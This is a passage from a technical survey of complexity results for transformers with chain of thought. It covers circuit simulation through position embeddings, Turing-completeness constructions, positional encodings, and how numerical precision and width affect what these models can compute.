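Li and colleagues prove in Lemma E.3 that the lookup works in every fixed-point format of this family. Doubling the range and halving the spacing makes the exponential of −B shrink much faster than the spacing, so it still rounds to zero. The printed induction has a sign error, since the sum for a match should alternate between +B and 0 rather than −B and 0, but the lemma still holds.

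The published construction needs a repair for NOT gates, which have only one input. It sets their second address to 0, but positions start at 1, so nothing matches, every exponential rounds to zero, and the softmax divides zero by zero. Setting the second address equal to the first fixes this without changing the gate's output, because the feed-forward formula ignores b for a NOT gate. The positions before the last input bit have no gate to compute, but their lookups also need a match, so they can use their own address for both inputs.

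The lookup depends on rounding. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that a fixed transformer of this type can fail if it runs at too high a precision, because small weights no longer round to zero. The XOR model is far from failing this way. With the same weights and exact arithmetic, an address with one wrong bit scores −7.5 and gets a weight of about 0.0006. The output layer then chooses token 0 or 1, which removes small errors before the next step. The total error is about 0.2% with 4-bit addresses, and it would take addresses of several hundred bits to cause a wrong token. Brösamle and Eckstein also note that an extra feed-forward layer could correct the copied values, so the construction would no longer need rounding.

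### Adding layer normalisation

The construction above leaves out layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Adding it would change all the chosen values.

Li and colleagues get around this with a different encoding. If half the coordinates of a vector are 1 and the other half are −1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so exact normalisation leaves the vector unchanged. They replace every coordinate with four, as follows:

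- 0 becomes (1, −1, 1, −1)
- 1 becomes (1, 1, −1, −1)
- −1 becomes (−1, −1, 1, 1)

Each group of four adds up to zero, so the whole vector does too. The next layer can recover the original value by averaging the first two numbers in a group. (The paper averages the new representation, but the average of all four numbers is always zero.) To turn a stored 0 into a 1, a layer adds (0, 2, −2, 0), which keeps the group's sum at zero.

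This quadruples the vector's width, to 72 coordinates for the XOR model, but the width is still O(log n). The argument works whether normalisation comes before or after each part of a layer, the two common arrangements. Brösamle and Eckstein use the same argument for their construction.

### Why the model has to write each result down

The two layers in this construction can evaluate circuits of any depth. The XOR circuit is already four gates deep, since gate 9 depends on gate 8, which depends on gate 7, which depends on gates 5 and 6. Chaining 999 copies of it computes the parity of 1,000 bits, using 6,993 gates at a depth of 3,996. The transformer for this circuit needs 13-bit addresses and a width of 45, but still only two layers.

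This works because the model feeds each result back as a token. A gate's output first appears in coordinate 4 after the last layer, too late for attention to use it. In the next run, the same value is in coordinate 1 before the first layer runs. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero.

Evaluating a circuit this way does not require attention. Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, replaced the whole transformer with one neuron that takes a weighted sum of the most recent tokens, applies a threshold, and appends the result, 0 or 1, to the sequence. The neuron uses the same weights at every step. They proved that it can evaluate any threshold circuit with s gates in O(s²) steps, whatever the circuit's depth. Each gate in a threshold circuit compares a weighted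 sum of its inputs with a cutoff, as AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates do.

The neuron has no position table or lookup, so at every step it multiplies the token written five steps earlier by its fifth weight. If the circuit has a wire from a gate whose value the neuron writes at time 2 to a gate it computes at time 7, the fifth weight must equal that wire's weight. Any other wire that spans five steps must then use the same weight, so the neuron computes the circuit incorrectly if the two wires need different weights.

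Magen and colleagues avoid such collisions with Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same difference. For example, the six differences in {1, 2, 5, 7} are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. A Sidon set with s members has to span roughly s² numbers to have enough distinct differences, which is why the number of steps is quadratic. They also proved that no construction with the structure shared by theirs and earlier ones can do better in the worst case.

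The neuron needs O(ns + s²) weights, about as many as the circuit has wires in the worst case, so it isn't a small model. It also needs a preprocessing step that converts the input into a longer string. This step depends only on n and s, so it can't contain the answer or a description of the circuit. For transformers, the result shows that repeated decoding supplies the serial computation, even when each step is extremely simple. Attention reduces the resources needed: with lookups by address, the model needs one step per gate and a vector of O(log n) coordinates.

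### Circuits and Turing machines

Theorem 3.3 also covers ordinary algorithms. Pippenger and Fischer showed in 1979 that circuits with O(t log t) gates can simulate a Turing machine that runs for t steps. A transformer can therefore do the same in O(t log t) decoding steps, so constant-depth, constant-precision transformers can solve every problem in P with polynomially many steps.

Other proofs simulate the Turing machine directly, with tokens that record its moves. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that in these proofs the model adds up all previous head movements to find the head's current position, searches for the last time the head was there, and retrieves the symbol that the machine wrote then.

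Circuits avoid this search. Gate 9 takes its inputs from gates 4 and 8 whatever the data, so the position table can list them in advance. The cell that a Turing machine reads next depends on everything it has done before, so the model has to work out the address as it goes. To do this in a number of steps proportional to t, the direct simulations in Brösamle and Eckstein's comparison need either precision that grows like log t or, in their own construction, depth and width that grow like log t. The circuit construction keeps depth and precision constant, but its position table grows with the length of the computation.

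### The other direction

The equality with P/poly also requires that polynomial-size circuits can do everything these transformers do. This is much easier to prove than the AC0 bound on a single pass, because P/poly puts no limit on depth, so a circuit can add n rounded numbers one after another.

Suppose a transformer has constant depth, constant precision and width O(log n), and decodes T tokens. As before, a constant number of gates can do each arithmetic operation on two numbers. For each of the n + T positions, attention compares the current vector with at most n + T others, using O(log n) operations per comparison. Everything else costs less. Vectors at earlier positions never change, so the circuit only has to compute each of them once. The total is

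O((n + T)² log n)

gates. The transformer may have different weights for each n, but P/poly allows a different circuit for each n too.

Converting a circuit with T gates gives a transformer that runs for O(T) steps, but converting a transformer that runs for T steps gives a circuit whose size is roughly the square of n + T. This difference doesn't matter for P/poly, because the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial, but it means that Theorem 3.3 doesn't equate T steps of CoT with circuits of size T.

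### Regular languages in linearly many steps

The theorem is most useful for problems with small circuits. A regular language is a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise, such as the binary strings that contain 1101 or those whose number of ones is divisible by 7. Li and colleagues state in Corollary 3.4 that every regular language belongs to CoT[n, log n, 1].

An automaton has a constant number of states, so a constant number of bits can store the current one. The next state depends only on those bits and one input symbol, so a constant-size circuit can compute it. Chaining n copies of this circuit and adding a constant-size circuit to check whether the final state is accepting takes O(n) gates. By Theorem 3.3, a transformer can evaluate these gates in O(n) steps.

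Composing permutations of five objects is a problem of this type. There are 120 such permutations, so an automaton with 120 states can track the composition so far. Li and colleagues define the decision problem as whether a given list of permutations composes to the identity, which leaves every object in place. Algebraists call this the word problem of S₅.

The constant isn't small if the model evaluates one gate per step. If each permutation is stored as a table of 25 bits, one for each pair of a place and an object, then composing two permutations takes 375 AND and NOT gates, and composing 1,024 takes 383,625. A transformer can evaluate more than one gate per step, so the construction gives an upper limit on the number of steps, and a good model may need fewer.

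In a 2023 workshop abstract, Li and colleagues needed polynomial width to solve this problem in O(n) steps. The published theorem reduces the width to O(log n).

### Why composing permutations separates the two cases

Theorem 3.5 formalizes the log-precision separation described earlier. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, then the word problem of S₅ is in CoT[n, log n, 1] but not in T[poly(n), log n].

The first half is Corollary 3.4. The second half depends on Barrington's theorem, which says that the word problem of S₅ is as hard as any problem in NC1. Barrington's proof shows how to encode any NC1 computation as a list of permutations, which is surprising because such a list doesn't look like a general-purpose computer.

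The idea is to represent 0 by the identity and 1 by a permutation that moves all five objects around in a single cycle. Take these two cycles and their inverses, written as lists in which the j-th entry is where j goes:

- γ = (2, 3, 4, 5, 1) and γ⁻¹ = (5, 1, 2, 3, 4)
- δ = (3, 1, 5, 2, 4) and δ⁻¹ = (2, 4, 1, 5, 3)

The composition γ∘δ∘γ⁻¹∘δ⁻¹ computes x AND y if the identity replaces γ and γ⁻¹ when x = 0, and δ and δ⁻¹ when y = 0. If either bit is 0, any remaining permutations cancel and the result is the identity. If both bits are 1, the result is (4, 1, 5, 3, 2). This is again a single cycle through all five objects (1→4→3→5→2→1), so it can represent a 1 in a larger calculation.

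NOT is simpler. If a list composes to the inverse of some cycle when x = 1 and to the identity when x = 0, composing it with the cycle gives the identity when x = 1 and the cycle when x = 0. If a later gate requires a different cycle from the one an earlier gate produced, composing with a fixed permutation on one side and its inverse on the other converts the earlier cycle into the required one.

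Each AND uses both of its inputs twice, so each level of the circuit makes the list at most four times as long. A circuit of depth D therefore becomes a list of at most 4^D permutations. An NC1 circuit has depth c log₂ n for some constant c, so its list has at most n^(2c) permutations, which is polynomial in n. Each permutation depends on only one input bit, so an AC0 circuit can write out the list. The method needs at least five objects because with four or fewer, repeating the four-part composition eventually gives only the identity.

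If a log-precision fixed-point transformer of constant depth and polynomial width could solve the word problem in a single pass, a TC0 circuit could too, by Theorem 3.2. Given Barrington's list as input, that circuit could compute any function in NC1, so all of NC1 would be inside TC0, which contradicts the assumption.

At constant precision, ruling out a single pass for the word problem requires no such assumption, because the problem contains parity as a special case. Replacing every 1 with the permutation (2, 1, 3, 4, 5) and every 0 with the identity turns a string of bits into a list of permutations. Swapping the first two objects twice puts them back, so the list composes to the identity exactly when the number of ones is even. A circuit for the word problem would also compute parity, so Theorem 3.1 rules out a single pass for both problems.

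## What do the position embeddings contribute?

In a transformer that computes the parity of 1,000 bits, only the position embeddings describe the parity circuit. The other weights would be the same for a different function.

The model has width 45, and its two layers contain twelve 45 × 45 weight matrices. Fewer than 120 of their 24,300 entries need to be nonzero. The position table has 7,993 rows of 45 entries, about 360,000 in total. For each of the 6,993 gates, 27 entries describe the circuit. One gives the gate's type, and the rest give the addresses of its two inputs, with 13 entries per address.

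Suppose the task is instead to check whether the 1,000 bits read the same backwards. A circuit of 4,499 AND and NOT gates can do this by comparing 500 pairs of bits and combining the results. Its addresses also have 13 bits, so the transformer for this task has the same weights as the one for parity and differs only in its table.

A computer processor works similarly. Its wiring stays the same for every program. It fetches an instruction, fetches the values at the addresses in that instruction, combines them and writes the result. In the transformer, each position embedding is an instruction, the tokens are the memory, and the sequence length determines which instruction comes next. But the program has no loops, so although the parity circuit repeats the same seven gates 999 times, the table lists every repetition separately.

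### Why the theorem gives P/poly and not P

Theorem 3.3 does not restrict how the table is produced, so it covers every family of polynomial-size circuits, including families that no algorithm can generate.

In the uncomputable problem from earlier, the input is n ones and the answer is "yes" exactly when the n-th computer program eventually halts. One gate is enough for each n. Both of its addresses point to the first input bit, which is 1, so an AND gate outputs 1 and a NOT gate outputs 0. The two cases differ in a single number, the gate-type entry at position n. The right number exists for every n, but no algorithm can compute it for all n.

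Li and colleagues describe in an appendix how to rule this out. If a Turing machine has to produce the transformer's parameters from the input length n, the class of problems the transformers can solve becomes exactly P. They can still solve every problem in P, because uniform circuits with O(T²) gates can simulate a Turing machine for T steps. They can't solve anything outside P, because an algorithm can generate the parameters and then run the model, all in polynomial time.

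The appendix gives no time limit for the machine that generates the parameters, but the argument needs a polynomial limit. With unlimited time, the machine could solve an extremely hard (though computable) problem about n in advance and write the answer into the table.

The parity table meets the condition. The j-th copy of the XOR circuit consists of gates 1000 + 7(j − 1) + 1 to 1000 + 7j. Its inputs are bit j + 1 and the last gate of the previous copy, except that the first copy uses bits 1 and 2. A short program can print the table from this rule.

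### Why the width grows with log n

Giving n positions different embeddings requires a width of at least order log n, because the number of possible vectors grows exponentially with width. The five-bit format in the XOR example has 31 possible values, so a vector with d coordinates has 31^d possible settings, and 7,993 positions need at least three coordinates. Squaring the number of positions roughly doubles that minimum. The construction uses 45 coordinates because it stores three addresses at each position, with one coordinate for each address bit.

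The model also needs this growth in width to store the circuit. For some constant c > 0, circuits with T gates compute at least 2^(cT log T) different functions. A constant-precision model that runs for O(T) steps has O(Td) bits in its position table and only O(d²) in its weights. If the width d grew more slowly than log T, there would be fewer models than functions, so no constant-precision construction could evaluate every circuit in O(T) steps.

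### Does the table do the work?

"Positional encoding" means any method of giving a transformer information about word order, including position embeddings. Li, Mao and Teng (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding*, object that some encodings add computing power of their own. They give the circuit construction as an example, because its embeddings store the circuit, so it is unclear how much of the power comes from the transformer itself.

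The impossibility results answer part of this objection. By Theorem 3.1, no constant-precision transformer without chain of thought can compute parity at every input length, whatever its position table, even the parity table above. Transformers with and without chain of thought both have the table, so it cannot explain what the extra decoding steps add.

The table does, however, contain everything specific to the task. The theorem shows that a transformer can follow any program written into it, not that it can work out the program. Some of the task-specific information can go in the prompt instead. Evaluating a circuit described in the input is a problem in P, so Theorem 3.3 provides a position table for that too. A model with this table can evaluate any circuit the prompt describes, up to a chosen size, and the table holds only the general procedure.

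Li and colleagues say it is not well defined to ask whether a separate transformer for each input length is realistic, since nobody has scaled inputs to arbitrary length. They add that developers commonly use larger models for longer inputs. The GPT design they analyse has a trainable embedding for each absolute position, so it needs more parameters for longer inputs. The smallest version of GPT-2, for example, has a trained position table of 1,024 rows with 768 entries each, about twice as many numbers as the parity table.

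The position embedding table would be a manageable size. A sequence of 262,144 positions needs 18-bit addresses and a width of 60, so its table would have about 16 million entries, while large current models have billions of weights. Kolaitis and Sengupta instead treat a transformer, as an idealisation, like a finite automaton, which handles strings of any length, and they consider only uniform circuits. They acknowledge that real context windows have a fixed limit, such as 256,000 tokens. With a fixed limit, one table can serve every input length if the user pads short inputs.

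Training is a bigger problem for the construction. Li and colleagues concede that length generalisation, meaning success on inputs longer than those in the training data, seems impossible for models that rely on trainable absolute position embeddings, because training never usefully updates the embeddings of positions beyond the longest training sequence. They note that a model could still generalise if it learned a solution that doesn't use these embeddings.

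The parity table fails even before it runs out of rows. Given 1,001 bits, the model starts writing at position 1,001. The table's instruction there is to negate token 1,001, which should be the AND of the first two bits but is now the last input bit. Later steps use the wrong value, and the final answer is wrong for three of every eight inputs.

### Keeping the program in the weights

Other proofs store the program in the weights, which can stay the same for every input length. They simulate a Turing machine, whose finite list of rules fits into a feed-forward network of constant size. The tape can be arbitrarily long, so instead of storing it, the model records what the machine did at each step and works out from this history which symbol the machine reads next.

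Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021), in *Attention is Turing-Complete*, used a transformer with an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that produces one vector for each step of the machine. Each vector contains the machine's state and the symbol under its head. From these, the feed-forward part computes the new state, the symbol to write and the direction in which the head moves. Once the machine has finished reading its input, the model finds the next symbol as follows:

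1. It adds up all the moves so far, counting a move to the right as +1 and a move to the left as −1. The sum is the number of the cell under the head.
2. It finds the most recent earlier step at which the head was on that cell.
3. It copies the symbol that the machine wrote there. If the head has never been on that cell, the symbol is blank.

Here is a short run with made-up symbols:

| Step | Cell under the head | Symbol written | Move |
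|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | b | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | c | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | d | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | e | +1 |

The moves add up to 1, so the head is on cell 1 at step 5. It was also there at steps 1 and 3, and step 3 is more recent, so the machine reads d.

This search lets the Turing machine construction work without a stored list of addresses. At position n, the position embedding of Pérez and colleagues contains only n, 1/n, 1/n² and constants. Their construction uses numbers of unlimited precision and hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring positions.

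### Comparing counts with the layer-norm hash

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) object in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer with layer normalisation can't represent an unbounded number such as n. They prove their equivalence with P by a similar simulation that takes one decoding step per machine step and works with or without positional encodings.

Attention itself can supply the position. The input begins with a start token. At position i, an attention head weights the i earlier tokens equally. The start token has value 1 and the rest have value 0, so the average is 1/i.

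The same averaging causes a problem when the model adds up the head's moves, because the result is the cell number divided by the position i. Cell 3 is stored as 0.3 at position 10 and as 0.5 at position 6, but cell 4 is also stored as 0.5 at position 8. Comparing the stored values directly would therefore match the wrong cells.

Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with what they call the layer-norm hash. For a cell number x at position i, the model forms the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i). Its mean is zero, so layer normalisation only rescales it to length 1, and the factor 1/i cancels. Cell 3 becomes (3, 1, −3, −1)/√20 at every position. The inner product of the vectors for cells q and k is

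(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

which equals 1 only if q = k. For cells 3 and 4 it is about 0.997, so the true match has the highest score and hard attention selects it.

If the head has visited the same cell several times, those steps all score 1. The model breaks the tie by adding a term that favours later steps. This term must be smaller than the gap between a match and the nearest mismatch, which shrinks quickly as the cell numbers grow. For cells 7,999 and 8,000 the gap is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the spacing between neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers just below 1. The proof therefore uses precision that grows like log n. It also assumes that a position cannot attend to itself and that each layer can apply a linear map before normalising, neither of which is standard.

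### How little positional information is enough

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, use a position encoding that marks only two tokens. Their transformer simulates a Post machine, which has a queue instead of a tape. At each step the machine removes a symbol from the front of the queue and adds one at the back, which is enough to simulate any Turing machine. The context window serves as the queue, so attention only has to find its oldest token.

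The position encoding is relative, meaning it depends on a token's distance from the current one. If the window has length s(n), the token s(n) − 1 places back gets the value 2, the current token gets 1, and all the others get 0. Attention then selects the token with the value 2. For longer inputs, the distance in this formula changes and all other parameters stay the same.

Li, Mao and Teng showed that a sliding window can replace positional encoding. As the window moves, one token enters and another leaves. The model can identify the one that left by tracking whether the window contains an odd or even number of each kind of token. For example, when a 0 enters a window holding 0, 1, 1, the number of zeros stays odd if a 0 leaves and becomes even if a 1 leaves. This lets the model operate the queue without finding the position of any token. Their implementation uses O(log n) bits of precision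 to compute the parities.

The claim that earlier proofs of Turing completeness rely crucially on positional encoding is too strong, since Merrill and Sabharwal's proof also works without it. But the broader point, that a transformer needs some source of information about order, is well supported.

Pérez and colleagues showed that the output of an encoder–decoder transformer with no positional encoding depends only on the proportions of the different symbols in the input, not on their order. Such a model gives the same output for aabb and aaabbb, so it can't determine whether the number of a's is even.

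In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) found a different limit for models that use constant-precision floating-point numbers. Such a model can recognise inputs with exactly five a's but not inputs with more a's than b's, even though only the second property can be determined from the proportions of tokens. The model adds its numbers from smallest to largest, so rounding can't reveal the order of the tokens. In this setting, the decoder can only register whether certain things have already occurred in its output. Once something has occurred, that stays true, so this information eventually stops changing. From then on, the next token depends only on the current one, so the output either ends or endlessly repeats a sequence of distinct tokens.

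Ahvonen and colleagues also showed that formulas in a simple counting logic can produce the same sequences directly from the input. This kind of transformer therefore gains no computing power beyond that of the formulas by reading back its own output. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction avoids this limit because its precision grows with the input, and Li, Mao and Teng's also has a sliding window.

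The constructions differ as follows:

| Construction | Positional information | What changes for longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, circuits | A separate vector for every absolute position, which stores a gate | The whole table, and the width |
| Pérez and colleagues, Turing machines | The functions n, 1/n and 1/n² | The precision |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, Turing machines | None; attention computes 1/i | The precision |
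| Li and Wang, Post machines | Relative: marks the current and the oldest token | The window and the marked distance |
| Li, Mao and Teng, Post machines | None; the window slides | The window and the precision |

### Rotary embeddings and longer inputs

Many current models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle proportional to the position. If the query at position i turns by iθ and the key at position j turns by jθ, their inner product depends on the positions only through the difference i − j. The value of θ varies across pairs, so some pairs respond to small distances and others to large ones.

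A fixed formula determines these rotations, so a rotary model lacks the trainable position vectors that Theorem 3.3 uses to store a circuit. The program has to be in the weights or the prompt. Li and Wang's construction is the closest in the table to rotary embeddings because it also depends only on distance. A rotary model could perform the same lookup with an extra fixed rotation in the query matrix, which would make the attention score highest at one chosen distance, provided the combined angles do not repeat within the window. The distance would then be part of the weights, so a longer window would need different weights.

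Recent theory also connects positional schemes to length generalisation. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) uses C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, whose programs correspond to transformers with ordinary softmax attention that can generalise to longer inputs. This correspondence comes from earlier work on an idealised learner, so it does not guarantee that gradient descent will find a solution that generalises.

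Without positional encoding, C-RASP programs with chain of thought can carry out any computation on inputs made of a single repeated letter, or of blocks of letters in a fixed order, as in aaabbc. They can't do this for arbitrary strings, but they can once they have relative positional encoding. Jiang and colleagues also trained transformers on languages that require non-linear arithmetic and report that the results support the theory.

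This limit seems to conflict with Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation, which handles arbitrary strings without positional encoding. Both results can be right if the simulation uses operations that C-RASP lacks, such as the layer-norm hash. In that case, the C-RASP results give no reason to expect that a model trained on short inputs would learn a version of this simulation that works on longer ones.

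## How do numerical precision and width change the result?

Theorem 3.3 needs only constant precision and O(log n) width. Real models are much wider, and many theoretical constructions use higher precision, so it matters what extra width and extra precision each add.

A number stored in p bits can take at most 2^p values, so with constant precision a single coordinate can't hold a position or a count once the input is long enough. With logarithmic precision, it can. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) explains that O(log n) bits can store any number up to a polynomial in n, with an error that shrinks polynomially. For n = 1,000, 30 bits cover the range from 0 to 1,000 in steps of about a millionth. One coordinate still can't hold the whole input, so the model has to spread the information out.

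Unbounded precision removes that limit. A single number can store the bits 1011 as the binary fraction 0.1011. Doubling it moves the first bit in front of the point, where a threshold can detect it. Brösamle and Eckstein note that a 2020 proof of Turing completeness by Bhattamishra and colleagues stores a machine's entire memory in the digits of the transformer's numbers, so the number of bits grows with the memory. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that researchers widely regard arbitrary precision as unrealistic.

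### Can a 16-bit model attend evenly to 257 tokens?

Theorists often assume logarithmic precision because it lets a transformer spread its attention evenly over n tokens. Li and colleagues doubt that language models need this ability. They point to LLaMA 2, which accepts up to 4,096 tokens but uses BF16, a 16-bit format with eight significant bits. BF16 can represent every whole number up to 256 but not 257, so they conclude that LLaMA 2 cannot attend uniformly to 257 tokens.

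Suppose 4,096 tokens all get the same score, so that each exponential is 1, and BF16 rounds after every addition. The softmax's sum stops at 256, because 257 rounds back down. Each token then gets a weight of 1/256, and the weights add up to 16 in exact arithmetic instead of 1. If 256 tokens have the value 1 and the rest have 0, the layer computes an average of 1 instead of 1/16. It also computes 1 if all 4,096 tokens have the value 1, because rounding stops that sum at 1.

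The argument is weaker for real software. BF16 can store 1/257 with an error of about 0.0015%, so the problem is only in adding 257 ones to get the denominator. According to *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), fused attention programs, such as FlashAttention and PyTorch's built-in version, keep intermediate values in 32-bit registers. In that format, a running sum of ones does not stop growing until 16,777,216. A textbook implementation rounds the scores and the softmax weights to BF16 before the next multiplication. In the same study, the two versions chose different tokens on 8% of prompts, so a model "in BF16" can behave differently depending on where the software rounds.

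In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal get a much higher limit because they ask when a weight of 1/n becomes too small to store. They prove that numbers with p bits allow at most 2^(2^p) nonzero weights. By their formulas, uniform attention is possible over about 10⁸ tokens in 16-bit floating point (float16), about 2,000 in an 8-bit format, and 2¹³⁴ in BF16, which is about 10⁴⁰ rather than the 10⁴² they give.

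The limits differ because exponent bits determine how small a weight can be, while significand bits determine how many equal terms a running sum can add before it stops growing. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that transformers using practical formats can recognise strings of m a's followed by m b's at practical lengths. A transformer could do this by giving each a the value +1 and each b the value −1 and checking whether the average is 0. This works in BF16 if the sum is exact, because BF16 can easily distinguish 2/4,096 from 0. If BF16 rounds after every addition, the method fails on 300 a's followed by 300 b's. The sum stops growing at 1 after 256 a's, and the b's then bring it down to −44/256, which wrongly indicates more b's than a's.

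Li and colleagues accept that a 16-bit format is not always best described as constant precision. Their transformers, trained in float16, learned to add numbers modulo 7 in a single pass, which Theorem 3.1 rules out for long inputs at constant precision. They explain that their sequences were too short for the theorem to apply and that float16 is "like log-precision" at these lengths. Float16 has 11 significant bits, and log₂ 2,048 is 11, so it has as many bits as a logarithmic bound would require for inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens. The TC0 bound therefore describes short inputs better, and the AC0 bound describes inputs too long to count in float16.

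### What a wide vector adds to each step

With O(log n) width, each decoding step in the circuit construction evaluates one AND or NOT gate. With polynomial width, a step can do much more. Li and colleagues prove that

CoT[T(n), poly(n), 1] = SIZE^AC0[1 + T(n)] (Theorem 3.8)

CoT[T(n), poly(n), log n] = SIZE^TC0[1 + T(n)] (Theorem 3.7)

for every polynomial T(n), including T(n) = 0. The classes on the right contain the problems that O(1 + T(n)) gates can solve when a gate may be an entire AC0 or TC0 circuit with polynomially many inputs. The extra 1 is for the step that produces the answer.

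One direction follows from the upper bounds on a single pass, because if an AC0 circuit can simulate each pass, a chain of T + 1 such circuits can simulate the whole run.

For the other direction, the model has to collect all the bits at one position and evaluate a constant-depth circuit on them:

1. Each position gets its own coordinate, and a feed-forward layer copies the token at position i into coordinate i.
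2. An attention layer gives every token so far the same very high score. Each exponential then rounds to B, the largest number the format can store. Their sum also sticks at B, so every weight is B/B = 1. The last position receives the full list of bits instead of their average.
3. Feed-forward layers evaluate the circuit, one level per layer.

The attention step uses the same kind of saturation that spoils the BF16 average. It assumes that an overflowing sum becomes the largest storable number. Standard floating-point hardware produces infinity instead, which would make the attention weights zero. Li and colleagues note that at logarithmic precision, the model can use approximately uniform attention and rescale the result.

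The feed-forward layers show why precision separates AC0 from TC0. To compute the AND of many bits, a layer sums xᵢ − 1 over the inputs. The sum is 0 if every bit is 1 and negative otherwise, and it stays negative even if it saturates. OR similarly depends only on whether the sum of the bits is positive. MAJORITY requires counting the 1s, which takes about log₂ n bits of precision.

Setting T(n) = 0 in the theorems shows that polynomial-width transformers without chain of thought solve exactly the problems in AC0 at constant precision and exactly those in TC0 at logarithmic precision. The upper bounds are therefore tight at this width.

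A wider transformer can compute parity in fewer steps. At constant precision, a wide model can compute the parity of ten bits in one step, using an OR over the 512 patterns with an odd number of ones. For 1,024 bits, it can compute the parities of 103 blocks and then combine them in groups of ten, taking 103 + 11 + 2 + 1 = 117 steps. The narrow model of width 45 takes 7,161 steps when it evaluates one gate at a time, because it needs 1,023 XORs of seven gates each. But the general construction would give the wide model tens of thousands of coordinates. At logarithmic precision, a wide model needs no intermediate tokens, because parity is in TC0.

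If any polynomial number of steps is allowed, the extra width does not let the model compute anything more. An AC0 or TC0 circuit has polynomially many simple gates, so polynomially many of these circuits combine into one polynomial-size circuit, which the narrow model can already evaluate.

### Why width still matters for a fixed number of steps

Theorem 3.9 states that width does help when the number of steps is limited to a particular polynomial. For every k and every precision s(n) = O(log n),

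CoT[n^k, log n, s(n)] ⊊ CoT[n^k, poly(n), s(n)]

The symbol ⊊ means that the second class contains everything in the first and more. The same holds without chain of thought.

The proof counts the functions that depend only on a fixed set of m = (k + 1) log₂ n input bits. The truth table of such a function has 2^m = n^(k+1) entries, so there are 2^(n^(k+1)) of these functions. Each can be computed by an AND of at most n^(k+1) ORs, one for each 0 in the table, so they are all in AC0.

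There are far fewer small circuits than tables. Describing a circuit with T gates takes at most about 3T log₂ T bits, because each gate needs a type and two addresses. For n = 1,024 and k = 1, circuits with 1,024 gates need about 31,000 bits, so there are at most about 2^31,000 of them. The tables have 20 input bits and 1,048,576 entries, so there are 2^1,048,576 tables, and most have no circuit of that size. As n grows, the same holds for C·n^k gates with any constant C. Li and colleagues choose a suitable table for each C at a different input length, which gives a single AC0 problem that circuits with O(n^k) gates cannot solve.

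A circuit with n^k′ gates, for some constant k′ larger than k, can simulate a narrow transformer that runs for n^k steps. By the counting argument, there is an AC0 problem that no circuit of that size can solve, so the narrow transformer cannot solve it in n^k steps. A wide transformer solves it in a single pass. Therefore no fixed polynomial number of steps makes up for the missing width on every problem.

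These problems are artificial because they consist of looking up entries in an arbitrary table. A wide transformer has enough weights to store the table, but a narrow one with a limited position table does not. The proof therefore shows that extra width helps with storage, but not whether it allows more sequential operations.

### Turing completeness with a fixed number of bits

Pérez and colleagues' proof of Turing completeness assumed unlimited precision, and Merrill and Sabharwal's needed precision that grows like log n. Li and Wang proved Turing completeness for transformers whose depth, width and precision all stay constant, with only the context window growing. Such a transformer can simulate a universal Turing machine, which runs any program it is given, so a single transformer can compute any computable function if the prompt includes the program.

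Li and Wang also prove that, whenever s(n) is at least n, constant-size transformers with a window of O(s(n)) tokens and any number of steps can solve exactly the problems that Turing machines can solve with O(s(n)) memory cells. In their notation, WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)]. A Turing machine can simulate the transformer by storing the tokens in the window and computing each new token from them. In the other direction, the transformer simulates a Post machine, using the window as a queue that holds the Turing machine's tape.

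Using less memory makes the simulation slower. A queue moves in only one direction, so going back one cell can mean cycling through the whole tape. Simulating t steps on s cells therefore takes O(t·s) tokens. For a million steps on 1,000 cells, that is up to about a billion tokens, ignoring constant factors. Brösamle and Eckstein list a 2026 follow-up by Li and Wang that reduces the per-step overhead from s to s^ε, where ε is a small positive constant.

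Transformers with polynomial-size context windows and unlimited steps can solve exactly the problems solvable with polynomial memory, a class called PSPACE. Most theorists expect this class to be larger than P. Li and Wang also cite Williams's 2025 theorem that any t-step computation on a multitape Turing machine can run in O(√(t log t)) memory. A long computation therefore doesn't need a window as long as its running time, although simulating it in a shorter window may take far more steps.

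Hard attention is the main remaining idealisation. Softmax approximates it poorly in long context windows unless rounding sets the small weights to zero, as in Theorem 3.3.

### Softmax without rounding to zero

Jiang and colleagues proved that transformers with softmax attention are Turing complete by simulating a counter machine instead of a Turing machine. A counter machine has a finite set of states and a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. The transformer writes one token for each transition. To check whether a counter is zero, it compares the number of tokens that raised the counter with the number that lowered it. This suits softmax, which can count by averaging, and the transformer doesn't have to search for a Turing machine's head position.

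Their attention multiplies all scores by log n, where n is the sequence length. Standard attention does not have this factor. Suppose that 1,000 wrong tokens each score 2 below the right one. With ordinary softmax, the wrong tokens together get about 135 times the right token's weight. If the scores are first multiplied by ln 1,000, each wrong token gets a millionth of the right token's weight, and together they get a thousandth.

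The simulation is exponentially slower than the Turing machine because a counter machine has to store a tape as one large number and count that number down to read a digit. Brösamle and Eckstein estimate that simulating t steps of a Turing machine takes a number of tokens exponential in t and precision proportional to t. Kolaitis and Sengupta list the same result under logarithmic precision. The two descriptions agree if the logarithm is of the whole sequence's length, since that length is exponential in t. The result shows that softmax doesn't rule out such simulations in principle, but it doesn't give a practical way to run programs.

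### Erasing finished steps

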